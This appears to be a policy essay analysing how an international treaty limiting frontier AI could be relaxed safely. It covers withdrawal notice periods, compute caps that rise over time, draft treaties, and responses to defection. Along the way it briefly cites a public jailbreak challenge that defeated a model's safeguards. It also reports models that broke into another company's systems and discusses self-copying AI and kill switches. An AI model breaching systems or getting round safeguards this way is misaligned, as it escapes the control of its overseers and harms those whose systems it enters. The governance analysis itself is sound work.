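A treaty might also require safeguards that withstand attack, but a trial that Finke describes shows that early success can be misleading. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. After the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the earlier result would have loosened its limits too soon.

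Waiting for a period without incidents seems worse than its medium score for accuracy suggests. The parties would learn little about what stronger models might do from several quiet years with limited ones. Anyone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident deliberately. One database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so the parties might never see a year without one.

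A global project would be easy to verify, but any country whose membership was required could keep the limits in place by refusing to join.

Finke therefore recommends combining a five-year agreement with conditions for relaxing it. The parties would set up an organisation at the start to draft these conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties accepted the conditions, the limit on training compute would rise in steps as the conditions were met. If the parties could not agree within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

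Finke's proposal draws on the ozone agreements. In 1985 countries committed to research on the ozone layer, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. AI moves too fast for governments to begin with research alone, so Finke would impose limits on the first day and leave only the conditions for lifting them to be negotiated later.

The plan is weakest if the parties never agree on those conditions. A government that wanted the limits gone could reject every draft and wait. Finke considers only a limit on training compute, so chip production could continue. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the world's stock of AI chips would grow about 119-fold in five years and 800-fold in seven. That would add a jump worth 1.8 or 2.5 years of ordinary progress, respectively, to any gains developers had made from better algorithms. Finke suggests letting a chosen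 group of members approve the conditions for everyone. This would stop a single government from blocking them, but an outvoted government would have more reason to leave.

### Why four months' notice?

Finke's plan lets a country withdraw with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be free of their own limits before that country finishes the data centre.

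The notice period should therefore be no longer than the outsider needs to build a data centre. The fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but one frontier data centre was built in about four, and Finke uses the shorter time. Four months is a fairly short notice period for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that other researchers have compared.

Construction could get faster, particularly for the smallest data centres the limit affects. Finke would also drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

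The calculation covers the threat from an outsider but not from another member. A member that withdraws may already have finished data centres full of chips, so it wouldn't need to build any. The others get four months' warning if it respects the notice period, and possibly none if it doesn't. In Gan's main example, cooperation was worthwhile only if the other side had at least 6.9 months to respond to cheating. A short notice period makes the agreement easier to join, but it also helps a member that wants to leave and race.

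### An agreement with no end date

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released in November 2025, would last indefinitely. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and they want governments to be prepared for a pause that lasts decades.

They suggest four conditions for lifting the limits:

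- Alignment researchers have a record, several years long, of solving the problems they set out to solve.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist on the misuse and spread of AI.
- A globally monitored project is ready to develop AI cautiously.

Governments could add other conditions for lifting the limits, such as a solution to mass unemployment or to the concentration of power. The treaty's Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, would have to agree unanimously to any major change. A conference would review the treaty every three years. These rules would protect the limits from short-term pressure. But if only one of the two governments became convinced that AI was safe, it could not lawfully resume development without withdrawing from the treaty.

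A country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and use the time to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government that was leaving in order to race would be unlikely to give these up willingly. The rule would still be useful, because a country that gave notice and kept its chips would reveal its intentions early. Scher and colleagues state that a country that withdrew would remain open to sanctions or attack.

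The draft goes further than Finke's plan in limiting the overhang. It bans research into more efficient training of general-purpose models, training spread over many unmonitored sites, and better AI chips and ways of making them. Factories that inspectors cannot monitor must stop producing AI chips. To prevent rapid breakout, the Executive Council may also cap annual chip production at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest growth.

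That cap is optional. The earlier estimates put the overhang after three years of a weak research ban at 0.4 years of ordinary progress if nobody makes new chips, and 1.5 years if chip sales keep growing. The size of the overhang would therefore depend on a decision that both governments had postponed until after they signed, when chip makers would have strong reason to lobby against a cap.

Scher and colleagues also say much less about how to lift the limits than about how to impose them. Their six-stage plan ends with the safe development of superintelligence, which they cover in a single sentence that includes no schedule for raising the limits and no rule for what to do if a step goes wrong.

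### Temporary projects and short waits

The members of a monopoly also have to decide who will control what it has built when it ends. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) discusses the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes so powerful that it is in effect a world government. Nobody knows how to design such a government well, so the note recommends an explicitly interim arrangement that the members must renegotiate after a set number of years, when AGI can help them think it through. The model is Intelsat, an international organisation for communications satellites that began in the 1960s under temporary rules.

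The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets the deadline at five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, but major decisions would need two-thirds. Members would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10^27 operations outside it, and the project could change that threshold as algorithms improved.

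Some of the safeguards would also make a breakup less dangerous. The founding members would each hold part of the encrypted weights, so none could leave with a working model. Their leaders would all have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. But the project would have to assemble the weights to run the model, and half its computing power would be in the United States, which might therefore be able to seize a working copy.

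The deadline for renegotiating may be unenforceable. Forethought expects that a project that reached superintelligence quickly could determine what happened next in the world, and whoever controlled it might refuse to renegotiate. The draft has no rule for a deadline the members miss. The proposal is tentative, and its author has become more hesitant about an international project since first writing it.

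Amodei proposes a much smaller restriction, under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. The company could still use older models to train the next one, so the wait would slow the feedback between AI and AI research without halting either. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the proposal to slowing from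 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

This criticism is fair if the wait is meant to replace a pause, but it matters less if governments use the wait while lifting one. The wait itself creates almost no overhang, and it gives testers a fixed period with each stronger model before that model helps build the next.

### How quickly could the limits rise?

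Suppose the parties decide to raise a cap on effective compute gradually when developers could already use 432 times the permitted amount. That is slightly less than the 475-fold gain estimated earlier for a three-year pause with no restrictions on chips or research. The cap then rises fourfold a year, which allows about half a year of ordinary progress each year.

If developers' capacity stays frozen, the cap reaches it when 4^*t* = 432, which takes about 4.4 years. If their capacity doubles every year, the cap gains on it only twofold a year, and the release takes 8.8 years. In general,

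*years to close the gap = ln(gap) / ln(yearly growth of the cap ÷ yearly growth of capacity)*

| What happens to capacity during the release | Yearly growth | Years to close the gap | Gap left after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | None | 4.4 | 27-fold |
| No new chips, weak research ban | 1.5-fold | 6.2 | 61-fold |
| Slow growth in chips and algorithms | 2-fold | 8.8 | 108-fold |
| Chips grow at the recent rate, no new algorithms | 2.6-fold | 14.1 | 183-fold |
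| Chips and algorithms grow at recent rates | 7.8-fold | Never | About 1,600-fold |

In the last case, capacity grows faster than the cap, so a collapse two years into the release would free almost four times as much capacity as a collapse on the first day. Raising the cap faster would not help much. Even at 15-fold a year, the rate at which frontier models were advancing before the pause, the release would take more than nine years.

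The parties therefore have to limit chips and algorithms before they begin to raise the cap. Limiting them from the start of the pause would be better still. A regime that let only an 11-fold gap build up could close it in under two years at the same fourfold rate, if capacity stayed frozen during that time.

Regulators also have to allow for better algorithms, because most proposals cap operations rather than effective compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a fourfold annual rise in permitted operations lets effective compute grow 12-fold a year, close to the rate before the regime. To limit that growth to fourfold, regulators could raise the cap by only a third each year.

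That requires them to measure algorithmic progress as it happens. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest doing this with a broad set of capability tests. Whenever a model used less computing power to match an earlier one, an expert panel would tighten the threshold accordingly. The researchers would not rely on the tests alone to decide what is safe, because nobody can design a test for a danger that nobody has thought of, and they recommend a substantial safety margin.

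A fixed timetable would defeat the purpose of a gradual release, since the parties need to be able to stop if a new model behaves badly. A 432-fold rise is slightly less than nine doublings, which would come every six months at a growth rate of fourfold a year. With a review at each doubling, if models failed three of the nine reviews and each failure added six months, the release would take a year and a half longer. The limits on chips and research would have to stay in force throughout, even though companies would have expected them to end.

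The parties could avoid this problem by limiting dangerous capabilities directly, for example with a ban on any AI that can copy itself to other computers without human help. Such a ban would not need a schedule for lifting it. But as Finke points out, nobody can yet define levels of capability precisely enough to stop developers from getting around them.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists have replaced a research pause with graded rules before. In July 1974, a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Nobody knew whether the resulting microbes could spread disease. The group also called for an international meeting early the next year to decide what should follow.

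The scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk. More hazardous experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them. A few experiments stayed off limits, including, as Scher and colleagues note, cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The US government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them in the following years as the research proved safer than many had feared.

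This is close to what Finke recommends. When the organisers called for the pause, they also arranged how they would decide on ending it, and their colleagues then returned to work in stages. Their example shows that a pause in research can end without a permanent ban or a return to unrestricted work.

The comparison fails in several respects. The pause was voluntary and lasted about seven months, which left little time for equipment or untested methods to accumulate. No government thought that the first laboratory to resume would gain a decisive advantage. Biologists were also containing organisms that do not plan an escape, whereas the models that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into another company's systems. Above all, biologists could relax the rules because they learned from experiments whose failure would probably have done limited harm. Safe experience with weaker AI is less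 reassuring if the next system could be the first whose failure nobody can correct.

### Getting ready for the last day

A fixed end date lets developers prepare in advance. Finke warns that those who expect the limits to expire could spend the final months getting ready to expand. Most of this preparation could be legal. They could order chips, build data centres, collect training data and hire staff, then begin their largest runs on the first permitted day, just as Britain began building new battleships on the first day allowed in 1937.

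A company that suspected its rivals of preparing early for the expiry date would have a reason to start even earlier. A government that expected to lose the race after that date might prefer to leave the agreement before it. The date would also give lobbyists on every side a single decision to focus on. Finke suggests that the parties might have to restrict these preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce just as members were losing interest in it.

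If the regime ended when a safety condition was met, rather than on a set date, nobody could be sure when to prepare for the end. But companies would work to satisfy the condition whether or not the danger had fallen.

A rising cap reduces the reward for preparation even if the end date is public. On the first day, a developer with 432 times the permitted capacity could use no more than a rival with four times, so the extra chips would bring no immediate advantage. They would still be valuable to a party that planned to cheat, so inspections and the limits on chip production should be the last parts of the regime to end.

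### After a disorderly collapse

None of these arrangements can guarantee an orderly end. If the regime ends suddenly, governments' options will depend on how much of it survives.

The regime's institutions might still be working after a theft of weights or an unexpected discovery. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could immediately tighten the limits on training, chip clusters and research for 30 days. If inspectors could no longer tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. These steps could not recover stolen weights, but they would allow time to look for the chips running them.

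When a government is suspected of defecting, the others need a fast way to establish the facts. The draft gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and requires it to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. Five days might be too long if Davidson is right that an open breakout could be over within days. Amodei says the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help prevent a false alarm from starting a race.

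The Council's procedures would also fail if the defector were the United States or China, because each can veto an inspection or an extension of the emergency limits. The remaining members would then have to act on their own. Under the draft, they would be expected to start with trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans where there is time, and could use cyberattacks, seize chips or strike data centres as a last resort. They must publicly state each action's targets and what would end it, so that other countries don't mistake it for the start of a wider war. Kill switches or chips that need regular approval from several countries would be quicker and less violent, but governments would have to install them years in advance.

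If the limits could not be restored, governments could still try to slow the race that followed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project would prefer the United States to pause as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seems determined to race regardless, the project would then have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down.

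Measures that need no foreign consent would matter most in that situation. A government could prepare a law in advance that took effect if the treaty failed. The law could require a waiting period before new models assist in AI research and place independent evaluators inside every frontier company. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would set progress back by about four months. The United States could have accepted that delay in 2026 and kept its lead, because the best Chinese models were seven or eight months behind. After a long pause that had brought the two countries level, it would have no lead to absorb the delay.
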